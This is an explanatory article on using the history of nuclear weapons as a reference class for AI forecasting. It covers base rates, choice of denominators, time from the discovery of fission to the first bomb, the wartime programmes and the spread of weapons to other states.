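# Nuclear weapons as a reference class for forecasting advanced AI

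## What a reference class is and what the nuclear record contains

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or warhead that gets its energy from splitting atomic nuclei, or from splitting some and fusing others. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. Eight other states own such weapons today, and nobody has used one in war since. Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often look to this history for figures on how many years the bomb took, how quickly rivals copied it, how often something went wrong, and how long governments needed to agree on limits. They are treating nuclear weapons as a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that the frequency of outcomes in the set can guide a forecast about the new one.

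### Forecasting from past cases

The usual illustration of the method is a school textbook project. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a textbook on judgement and decision making. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the book. Fox had known how similar teams had done when he wrote down his own estimate, but it was as optimistic as everyone else's.

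The other curriculum teams were the reference class, and the 40 percent was a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class. The outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases before looking at the details of the case in hand. The team had taken the inside view, reasoning from its own outline and the couple of chapters it had already written. A base rate is only the starting point for a forecast. If you know only that a woman lives in New York, the best guess of her height is the average for the city's women. If you then learn that her son plays centre for his school basketball team, a higher guess makes sense. Kahneman regards the accuracy of Fox's figures for the team as a fluke, and claims only that a properly chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies.

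A reference class for AI is hard to choose properly because no earlier project has built a machine with general human abilities. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, concedes that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented but starts from reference classes anyway. One reason to do so is that people overestimate how unusual their own problems are. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers strongly tend to see their problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past, so the feeling that nothing compares with AI is weak evidence that nothing does. Another reason is that the inside view has no track record here. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's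 main weaknesses, since nobody can yet score a model that predicts when such a machine will arrive.

AI forecasters have used both inside and outside views. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, an inside view built on an explicit model of how AI may develop, with Tom Davidson's 2021 forecast, which started from reference classes. A drawback of the outside view is that different reference classes give very different answers. Freitas-Groff's starting estimates for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he uses and how he combines them.

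Nuclear weapons are among the most popular candidate reference classes for advanced AI. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) gives three reasons for using the bomb as a reference case. Its importance to world affairs was clear from the start, historians have studied it very closely, and all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build it, which allows some comparison between attempts. The other common reason is danger on a global scale. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this danger and adds that nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers making agreements they could verify.

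These are good reasons to study the bomb, but they don't show that its figures are typical. If you pick a case because it turned out to be momentous, you leave out the technologies that informed people expected to be momentous but that stalled, and a duration taken only from successes will tend to be too short. Ord says to treat the bomb's history "not as a map to one's destination" but as the account of someone who travelled in a nearby land. An article from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the differences between the two technologies matter more than the similarities, since tens of firms and countries develop AI.

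### Why the unit of exposure matters

Some base rates are per case, like the share of textbook teams that gave up. Others are per unit of exposure, such as calendar years, crises, or weapon-years (one weapon kept for one year), over which a forecaster counts events. The choice of denominator can change the forecast severalfold.

In an invented record, two rival states have six serious false alarms over 40 years. They also go through 24 crises and keep an average of 40,000 warheads between them, which makes 1.6 million weapon-years. The base rate is therefore 0.15 false alarms per year, 0.25 per crisis, or 3.75 per million weapon-years, and all three figures are correct. If the rivals have since cut their arsenals to a combined 12,000 warheads and will face ten crises in the next decade, the yearly rate gives a forecast of 1.5 false alarms for the decade, the rate per crisis gives 2.5, and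 the rate per weapon-year gives 0.45.

The highest of these is more than five times the lowest. More arithmetic on the six false alarms won't settle which is right, because that depends on what causes false alarms. If tense operators misread ambiguous signals, crises are the right unit. If individual weapons or their electronics malfunction, weapon-years are better. People use calendar years when they don't know the cause, but this works only if the other quantities stay roughly constant.

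The AI counterpart of a nuclear weapon is unclear. It might be a trained model, a running copy of one, or a company that operates thousands of copies. Freitas-Groff faces a version of this problem and, instead of choosing one unit, estimates risk over ten years, over fifty years, and per event. Some risks, such as an asteroid strike, build up year by year, while others come from a one-time event, such as the invention of a technology. A yearly nuclear figure can't simply be used to estimate the second kind.

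### The physics and the dates

A neutron that hits the nucleus of a uranium atom can split it in two, a process called fission, which releases energy and more neutrons. If the neutrons from each split cause more than one further split on average, the number of splits grows exponentially in a chain reaction. A single split releases very little energy in everyday terms. According to Ord, the number of splits must grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude to split a useful share of the material.

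Ordinary uranium will not explode this way because only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a different nuclear mass) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't. The two are chemically identical, so raising the share of uranium-235, known as enrichment, takes huge industrial plants. Separating isotopes took about 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. The other route is plutonium. A nuclear reactor turns some uranium-238 into plutonium-239, which chemists can separate far more easily, but a plutonium bomb is harder to design because explosives have to crush the metal inward very fast and very evenly. Both routes require a material that does not occur in usable form in nature, which is why inspectors watch enrichment plants and reactors.

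The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. The United States exploded the first nuclear device in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, and bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In October 1962 the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five that had already tested one promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

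Arsenals kept growing for almost two decades after that. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally for the Federation of American Scientists, puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and dates most of the fall since then to the 1990s. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

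### Who has nuclear weapons in December 2026

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

| State | All warheads | In military stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
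| France | 370 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States keep dismantling retired ones. The usable stockpile is rising. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports about 130 more usable warheads than a year earlier, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 2025 as the ninth consecutive year of increase. Anyone who works with weapon-years has to decide whether a retired warhead in storage counts as exposure. It surely does for an accident during dismantling, but not for a launch on a false alarm.

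The figures are less exact than they look, because most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles and the end of New START removed one of the few official sources. The table's figure of 60 warheads for North Korea is an estimate of how many it has assembled, but it may have produced enough material for at least 90. The agreement between the published tallies is not independent confirmation, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda worked on both the federation's tally and the Stockholm chapter, and the Ban Monitor's publisher cooperates with the federation.

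The count of nine nuclear-armed states depends on how possession is defined. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) counts a state as a possessor if it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver, even if it has never tested one. It excludes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their soil. Since a test isn't required, a tenth possessor could in principle exist for some time before outsiders knew about it.

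Iran is the obvious place to look for a change. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had still not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency back into any of the bombed sites by 13 November 2026. The agency did not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contained nuclear material. A deliverable weapon requires much more than an enrichment plant, and press counts that month were unchanged. The headline of Euronews' *9 دول وأكثر من 12 ألف رأس نووي* (2026) still gave nine states and more than 12,000 warheads.

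### What the record could tell a forecaster

"Advanced AI" has no single agreed meaning. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, which is close to what most people who use the nuclear comparison mean. Forecasts vary a good deal with the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. (By the start of 2026, other methods gave much earlier dates, with prediction markets centred on the 2030s.) The arrival of the atomic bomb is easier to define because the Trinity test was an unmistakable event with a known date.

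Most writers who compare AI to nuclear weapons are looking for policy lessons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that make the comparison and defends it against the objection that the two technologies are too different. She argues that they don't need to be alike for the comparison's main uses, which are to supply concepts such as deterrence, warn of approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable to discuss. She also considers it useful to find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

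That defence does not stretch to numbers. A forecaster who borrows a duration or an accident rate from the nuclear record is betting that whatever produced the figure also operates in AI, and if it doesn't, the figure is just wrong. So each number needs its own case for carrying it over. There are five kinds, each with a question about AI that it might help to answer:

1. Development time is the interval from a stated starting point, such as the discovery of fission, to a working weapon. Once the key idea is in hand, how long might advanced AI take?
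2. The rate of proliferation is the pace at which further states acquired the weapon. How long could the first developer of advanced AI stay ahead, and how many others would catch up?
3. The frequency of close calls (incidents or crises that could have led to nuclear use and did not) and of accidents with the weapons themselves. How often will people who operate a dangerous technology under pressure come near disaster?
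4. The non-use record is the absence of any nuclear use in war since August 1945. How much reassurance should a long run without catastrophe give? Laplace's rule of succession is one way of turning such a run into a probability.
5. The time that governments took to reach arms control agreements. How soon could they agree on limits for AI?

The nuclear record contains much more data on some questions than on others. Five powers tried to build a bomb during the Second World War and one succeeded, so the most quoted development time comes from a single finished project. The data on proliferation consist of a handful of dates. There are more accidents and false alarms, but the states that had them decided what to disclose. If the reference class is world-changing technologies in general, the whole nuclear record is one case.

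## How long it took from the discovery of fission to a working bomb

According to Ord's case study, the United States had a working bomb about six and a half years after the discovery of fission. The American government had no serious involvement for about the first half year. It then made a minor commitment for three years, when a poorly funded committee oversaw the research, and a major commitment for three years under the army. Ord rounds these lengths; by his own dates, the first phase lasted about nine months and the other two slightly under three years each.

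Choosing the Trinity test or Hiroshima as the end of the interval changes its length by only three weeks, but the start is much less clear.

### Where the clock starts

Most accounts start with Otto Hahn's discovery of fission in December 1938 because it set off the race for the bomb, but some of the relevant work was done earlier. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a neutron chain reaction in September 1933, within days of a lecture in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard didn't know of an element that would sustain the reaction, and his experiments failed to find one. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium nuclei by bombarding them with neutrons, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. A 1989 Physics Today article by a member of the group dates their first report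 to 10 May 1934.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the Trinity test |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea of a chain reaction | September 1933 | 11 years 10 months |
| First report from Fermi's group | May 1934 | 11 years 2 months |
| Hahn's discovery of fission | December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| First US government committee on uranium | October 1939 | 5 years 9 months |
| Leslie Groves takes charge of the Manhattan Project | September 1942 | 2 years 10 months |

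The longest interval is more than four times the shortest. The intervals that start with Szilard or Fermi include years when nobody was building a bomb, because nobody knew that uranium could split. Those years are weak evidence of how hard a bomb is to build. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, blames the delay in discovering fission on missteps, misfortune and oversights, and points out that no theory had led physicists to expect it.

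Counting from Groves's appointment in September 1942 has the opposite fault, because the resulting figure of three years leaves out earlier progress. By then, American chemists had isolated plutonium, British physicists had worked out that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, and Fermi was eleven weeks away from the first self-sustaining reactor. Choosing a starting date is no easier for AI, where people disagree about which discovery, if any, corresponds to fission.

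A peacetime technology would probably take longer than even the middle figure of six and a half years, because war broke out in Europe less than a year after Hahn's discovery. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, a computer scientist's notes on the standard history, estimates that the bomb would have arrived several years later without the Manhattan Project.

### What the crash programme cost

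The American programme spent $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Half of that was spent in 1944, when it amounted to about 0.4 percent of US GDP. (Elsewhere Ord puts the peak at a two-thousandth of GDP, which must be a slip, since his own spending figures give the higher share.) Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. Because conditions were so bad and turnover was so high, about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. The programme cost as much as nine days of military spending, a modest sum for a country at total war.

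The programme had spent only about $15 million by late 1942, and it spent more than 100 times as much in the next three years. An outsider tracking the budget would have seen almost no spending for the first half of the period.

Much of the later spending went toward finishing the bomb sooner. According to Windows on Theory, whenever the managers faced a choice between several approaches, they pursued all of them so that the failure of any one would not stop the project. They developed the uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel and had both ready within days of each other.

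Money sped up some steps more than others. Ord separates steps that needed "insight", where a few very talented people can make sudden progress, from steps that needed "grind", where large amounts of money and less skilled labour produce steady progress. Enriching uranium was mostly grind, and 89 percent of the cost of the main method, gaseous diffusion, went on building the plant. Recognising fission took insight, and the world's physicists and chemists missed it for four years. Once the news was out, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. Implosion, the inward crushing that a plutonium bomb needs, also took insight. Ord doubts that the project would have mastered it in time without the experts John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

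Budgets understate the importance of scientific insight. All the scientific work came to about 8 percent of the project's cost, but no country could have found many more first-rate physicists within six years at any price. The six and a half years therefore include both time spent reaching insights and time spent on sustained work. A planner who knows the design can estimate how long the sustained work will take and shorten it by spending more, but nobody could have predicted when fission would be recognised.

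### Five wartime programmes and one bomb

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had bomb programmes during the war, but only the American one produced a bomb by August 1945. One in five is a poor base rate because the programmes were not independent. British scientists joined the American project in 1943, and Soviet spies copied its documents. The rate also counts the Soviet Union and Britain as failures, although both built a bomb later. The count of five is also debatable, and including France would make the rate one in six. *Piles of piles* (Reed 2020), a survey of early reactor experiments, describes six that a Paris group ran between March 1939 and January 1940, at about the same time as Fermi's first work in New York. Two of the group's leaders later moved to England with a supply of heavy water.

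The sample is more useful for showing where such projects stall. Lack of political commitment was the most common obstacle, and it nearly stopped the Americans too. In 1941 Britain sent over its MAUD Committee's report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade the US government to act. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans would have finished during the war without British help. Britain lacked the industrial capacity to spare. The Soviet programme lost its priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and in 1943 it still had only about 20 scientists. Japan had about 100 researchers. Both the Soviet Union and Japan were short of uranium.

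Germany is the most instructive failure because it started early and could have paid for a bomb. It spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. To make plutonium, Germany needed a reactor, and a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The options were graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and concluded that it was unsuitable. That left heavy water, which came from a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord and Reed both give the usual account, in which Bothe's measurement was simply wrong and led Germany to give up the easier route.

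Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They reran Bothe's experiment in a modern simulation and found his absorption figure about 20 percent too high, because he had used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The Americans used the same wrong value but had purer graphite. By the researchers' corrected figures, the German material had more than four times as much neutron-absorbing impurity, chiefly boron, as the best graphite in Fermi's reactor. The American graphite came from an unusually pure petroleum coke that an electrode maker in Pennsylvania had discovered, and the War Production Board took over the capacity of the largest graphite firm to produce enough graphite. Germany was short of every kind of coke and needed it for steel.

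This version fits the documents better. A German army review of February 1942 acknowledged the boron contamination but still rejected graphite, on the grounds that nobody could make it any purer. This version also changes the lesson for forecasters, because another team might have avoided a laboratory blunder, but any team in wartime Germany would have run into the shortage.

The layout of the reactor also caused trouble. Natural uranium works best as separate lumps spaced through the moderator in a lattice, an arrangement Szilard thought of in July 1939. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures until they learned of the lattice through espionage in 1943. In Germany, Werner Heisenberg's group preferred alternating layers. Reed shows that a rival group under the army physicist Kurt Diebner built a lattice in the summer of 1942, well before February 1945, when Ord dates the first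 German one. By late 1943 Diebner's design, with uranium cubes in heavy water, had given the best German results, yet Heisenberg's group built its next reactor with plates. Germany's last reactor used cubes, but it had not sustained a chain reaction when Allied troops captured it in April 1945.

By then Germany had long since given up on building a bomb before the war ended. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the munitions minister, that Germany could not produce one because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale, and Speer approved little more than building work. Groves took over the American project three months later. Only one country made an all-out attempt during the war, and it succeeded. The success rate was one in five for all programmes and one in one for all-out attempts, but both samples are too small to support much of a conclusion.

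### What scientists could estimate beforehand

Physicists' estimates of the bomb improved quickly after the discovery of fission. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, put it at 44 tons of uranium. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough with fast neutrons. The MAUD report of July 1941 estimated 10 kilograms and predicted an explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than it needed, and exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons. The report's prediction of the yield was therefore too low by roughly a factor of four, but it was accurate enough for planning.

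The MAUD report estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. The report, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, also predicted that the material for a first bomb would be ready by the end of 1943. This was more than a year and a half too early, though the prediction assumed that no major unforeseen difficulty would arise.

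American scientists predicted the timing much more accurately. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton delivered a report, now held by the National Security Archive, on the bomb's chance of success, destructive effect, time required and cost. The committee expected bombs in three or four years if the country made every possible effort. The United States bombed Hiroshima three years and nine months later, as Reed points out. The committee's cost estimate of $80 million to $130 million was too low by a factor of at least 14.

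In December 1941 Compton also drew up a timetable for the plutonium route:

| Step | Compton's target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | 1 October 1942 | 2 December 1942 |
| Pilot plant running | 1 October 1943 | Reactor started 4 November 1943 |
| Usable quantities of plutonium | 31 December 1944 | Shipments from the main reactors began in February 1945 |

The accuracy of these forecasts is easy to overrate. The managers treated the date as fixed and let spending rise to meet it, so a forecast could get the date right while badly misjudging the size of the job. The forecasts also come from the one programme that succeeded, and from a point when much of the physics was settled. Windows on Theory stresses how much physicists could calculate with pen and paper by then, and argues that there is no comparable way to predict what future AI systems will be able to do. Before 1938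 physicists had no basis for such calculations either, and Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power was the respectable view.

### The jump in explosive power

The bomb is also a standard example of sudden technological progress. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) estimates that, at the earlier rate of progress, explosives would have taken about 7,000 years to reach the bomb's power per kilogram. This estimate assumes exponential improvement since gunpowder, and implies that explosive power had doubled only about once every six centuries. A straight-line trend, or an exponential one that leaves out gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

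Explosive power per dollar may not have jumped when nuclear weapons arrived. AI Impacts estimates that one more early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT. The evidence is thin, since the bomb's price comes from an anecdote about its pilot and the TNT price dates from around 1920. The comparison also leaves out the cost of delivery, and including it would favour the nuclear bomb, which needs only one aircraft.

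Grace attributes the jump in explosive power to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources of very different strength with nothing in between, and sees no obvious equivalent in AI. People sometimes attribute it to the chain reaction, because little happens below its threshold, but older explosives also rely on chain reactions. Forecasters also can't infer how long the work took from the size of the jump. If explosive power had risen smoothly from the discovery of fission to 1945, each of those years would still have added roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

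### The hydrogen bomb

The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light nuclei, in November 1952. As with the fission bomb, the development time depends on the starting point. Counting from Trinity gives a little over seven years, close to the six and a half years for the fission bomb. Counting from the summer of 1942, when a group under Oppenheimer and Teller studied the idea, gives ten. President Truman publicly committed the country to the weapon only in January 1950, after a debate in which, as Windows on Theory notes, supporters of an all-out programme relied on inflated estimates of Soviet capabilities. The test took place two years and nine months after that decision, and Groves had needed almost exactly as long for the fission bomb.

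The match is suggestive, but the two cases are far from independent. The same country built both weapons, largely at the same laboratory, and the second needed the first as its trigger. The designers' calculations were also still unreliable after a decade of experience. They expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded 15 because one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel contributed to the explosion when they had assumed it would not.

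## How fast nuclear weapons spread to other states

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb four years and six weeks after Trinity. People often cite this interval when discussing how long the first developer of advanced AI could keep its lead. Eight more states have acquired nuclear weapons since then, at irregular intervals.

### Ten states and their dates

| State | First test | First usable weapon, where the date differs |
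|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | |
| France | February 1960 | |
| China | October 1964 | |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Between 1967 and 1979 |
| India | May 1974 | Possibly later |
| South Africa | None acknowledged | About 1979 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | About 1990 or a little earlier |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 2009 on a stricter test |

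Israel, South Africa and Pakistan are hard to date because they built their weapons in secret. Israel still doesn't acknowledge having any. Many historians say it had a crude bomb by 1967. The project lengths in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans 2012), a study of why some bomb projects succeed and others fail, put the date at 1973. *nuclearWeaponStates*, a dataset for the R programming language, uses 1979, when an American satellite recorded a flash over the southern ocean that may have been an Israeli test. South Africa finished its first device around 1979, dismantled its small arsenal around 1990 and admitted to it only in 1993. Because South Africa disarmed, only nine of the ten states that acquired the bomb still have it. Pakistan had usable weapons years before it tested one.

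A nuclear test may not settle when a state acquired nuclear weapons. India described its 1974 device as a peaceful explosive, so it may not meet Our World in Data's criterion of a deliverable weapon. Hymans dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he judges that its 2006 test failed.

Five states had nuclear weapons by October 1964, a little over 19 years after the Trinity test. The next five took another 42 years to get them. Nobody has identified a new nuclear state in the 20 years since North Korea's first test.

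### How much time espionage saved the Soviet Union

The four-year Soviet lag would have been longer without spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the device the Soviets tested in August 1949 was close to a copy of it. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved one to two years, which would put an unaided Soviet bomb in 1950 or 1951. The later date fits the Soviet test of a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951. An unaided bomb could have taken even longer, because stolen information had also helped with the reactors that made the plutonium.

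The British case suggests why the saving was not larger. British scientists had worked on the American bomb and knew much of the design at first hand, yet Britain still needed six years from its decision in 1946. A country that has a bomb design must still obtain uranium ore and build a reactor. Such information can spare a team some dead ends, such as the uniform reactor mixtures that Soviet physicists had been considering until 1943.

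Hiroshima taught everyone the most useful fact about the bomb, which was that it worked. *nuclearWeaponStates* dates the start of the Soviet program to 22 August 1945, just over two weeks later, when Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria in charge, because the work had received little official attention before then. Much of the reason for the short lag is therefore that the Soviet government began spending heavily as soon as it knew a bomb was possible.

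### How many states tried

The proportion of states that acquired nuclear weapons depends on which states are counted. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) reviews each country's nuclear history and finds that 31 have at least explored a weapons programme since the late 1930s. According to one published summary of the paper, 17 of these launched a programme, while another gives 16. Both summaries say that ten acquired deliverable weapons.

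| Denominator | Number | Share that acquired weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Present members of the United Nations | 193 | 5 percent |
| States that explored the option | 31 | 32 percent |
| States that launched a programme | 16 or 17 | 59 to 63 percent |

The relevant share is 5 percent for a country about which nothing else is known, and about 60 percent for one whose leader has just ordered a bomb. None of these shares is an annual rate. They also depend on a judgement about intentions, which governments conceal, and researchers disagree most about where to draw the line between exploring a weapons program and launching one.

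### Later programmes did worse

The bomb has become harder to build, even as knowledge of how to build it has spread. Hymans lists 17 dedicated programmes, meaning those with a clear commitment from the top political leadership. He measures the length of each from that commitment to the first successful test, to an untested but operational weapon, or to the date the state gave up.

| Programme began | Succeeded, with years taken | Abandoned, with years spent |
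|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, United Kingdom 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 | None |
| Since 1970 | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 |

All seven of the early programmes succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones succeeded, and those took about seventeen years. Iran's programme, counted as starting in 1985, was unresolved.

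The fall in the success rate is hard to attribute to chance. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 17 programmes, the probability that all seven early programmes succeeded would be about 1 in 160. This slightly overstates the evidence, because whoever chose the 1970 cutoff already knew the outcomes. The evidence that successful programmes became slower is much weaker. The later average of seventeen years comes from only three widely varying cases, of 5, 18 and 29 years, and South Africa was quicker than five of the seven early programmes. The early average is also uncertain. Israel's project lasted 9 years if it ended in 1967, 15 by Hymans's dates, and 30 according to *nuclearWeaponStates*, which counts from 1949. Using 30 years instead of 9 raises the early average from under seven years to nearly ten.

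The choice of which programmes to count may inflate the early success rate. Hymans classes Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland as states that only tentatively explored nuclear weapons. He also notes that Yugoslavia's programme appears to have been downgraded to "exploratory" in the dataset he started from because it came to nothing, and he restores it. If early failures were downgraded in the same way, the perfect early record is partly a result of the coding. Counting those three countries as failures would make the early score seven out of ten, and counting Taiwan as one would make the later score three out of eleven. The success rate would still fall between the two periods, as Hymans says it does under other codings, but far less sharply.

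### Why the spread slowed

An account of how nuclear weapons spread has to explain both why so many later programmes failed and why so few states started one. An explanation that fits one of these facts well often fits the other badly.

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2013 essay, Hymans argues that bomb projects succeed when scientists control their own work, and that this depends on state institutions. Where rules protect officials from political meddling, leaders tend to leave the experts alone. Under neopatrimonial government, in which one man rules through personal loyalty, leaders interfere and promote flatterers. Iraq, for example, spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Hymans credits the success of China, an apparent exception, to General Nie Rongzhen, who shielded the scientists from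 Mao's politics and finished three years early. On the original schedule, the project would still have been unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began. Lack of money doesn't explain the failures well, because the states that failed were richer per person, on average, than those that succeeded.

Reviewers admired the argument but found cases it doesn't explain well. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), a set of reviews of the book, Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union had neopatrimonial institutions and still ran the second fastest programme in history. Gaurav Kampani objects to the book's account of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 but they made little progress. Kampani blames a shortage of skilled staff, weak industry and a domineering chief scientist, and asks why the same regime managed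 to build missiles and chemical weapons.

Fuhrmann also lists the ten programmes in states that scored low on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Four of them succeeded, compared with six of the other seven, which supports Hymans. But China and India, the two low-scoring states that began before 1970, both succeeded, while only two of the eight that began later did. The numbers are too small to prove much, but the split suggests that something besides institutions changed around 1970.

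An obvious candidate is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Its early effect is hard to see in the list of programmes, because nine began between 1970 and 1985, a faster pace than before the treaty. Hymans adds that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, and that neither the inspectors nor Western intelligence knew about Iraq's huge secret project until the Gulf War of 1991 exposed it. The treaty more plausibly explains the slowdown after 1985, since only Syria is known to have started a dedicated programme after that year. But the Cold War also ended in this period, and the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

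The evidence that outside supplies matter is firmer. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received such help were more likely to start and to complete a weapons programme, especially if they faced security threats. Withholding help should slow a programme down if providing it speeds one up. Some of the association may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek a reactor. Hymans thinks that civilian aid can even hold back weapons programmes in badly run states, because their best scientists use the contacts to emigrate. He documents this for Yugoslavia, but Fuhrmann, in his review, finds little sign of it elsewhere.

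Security guarantees could explain why some of the most capable states have not built nuclear weapons. Michael Chase, another reviewer in the roundtable, notes that well-run American allies such as Japan and South Korea would be the most likely to succeed quickly if they tried. South Korea did try, but gave up in 1978 after heavy American pressure. But France launched its programme in 1954 while a member of NATO, so a guarantee is evidently not always enough.

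Coercion has a mixed record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes. Israel's air strike on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 appears to have ended Syria's programme, and the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's. But Hymans argues that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 set off Iraq's secret weapons project in the first place. In his view, the half-built reactor was no real threat, and the attack united Iraqi scientists in support of building a bomb.

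Simple lack of demand explains the states that never started better than any of these explanations does. A common assumption is that more than forty states have latent capability, meaning that they could build a bomb within a few years if they chose to. Hymans questions this. His book quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons establishment, who say that any well-industrialised country with the will and the money could do it in under three years. No programme on his list was that fast, including the Manhattan Project. But even if only half as many states are capable as is usually assumed, most of them have abstained.

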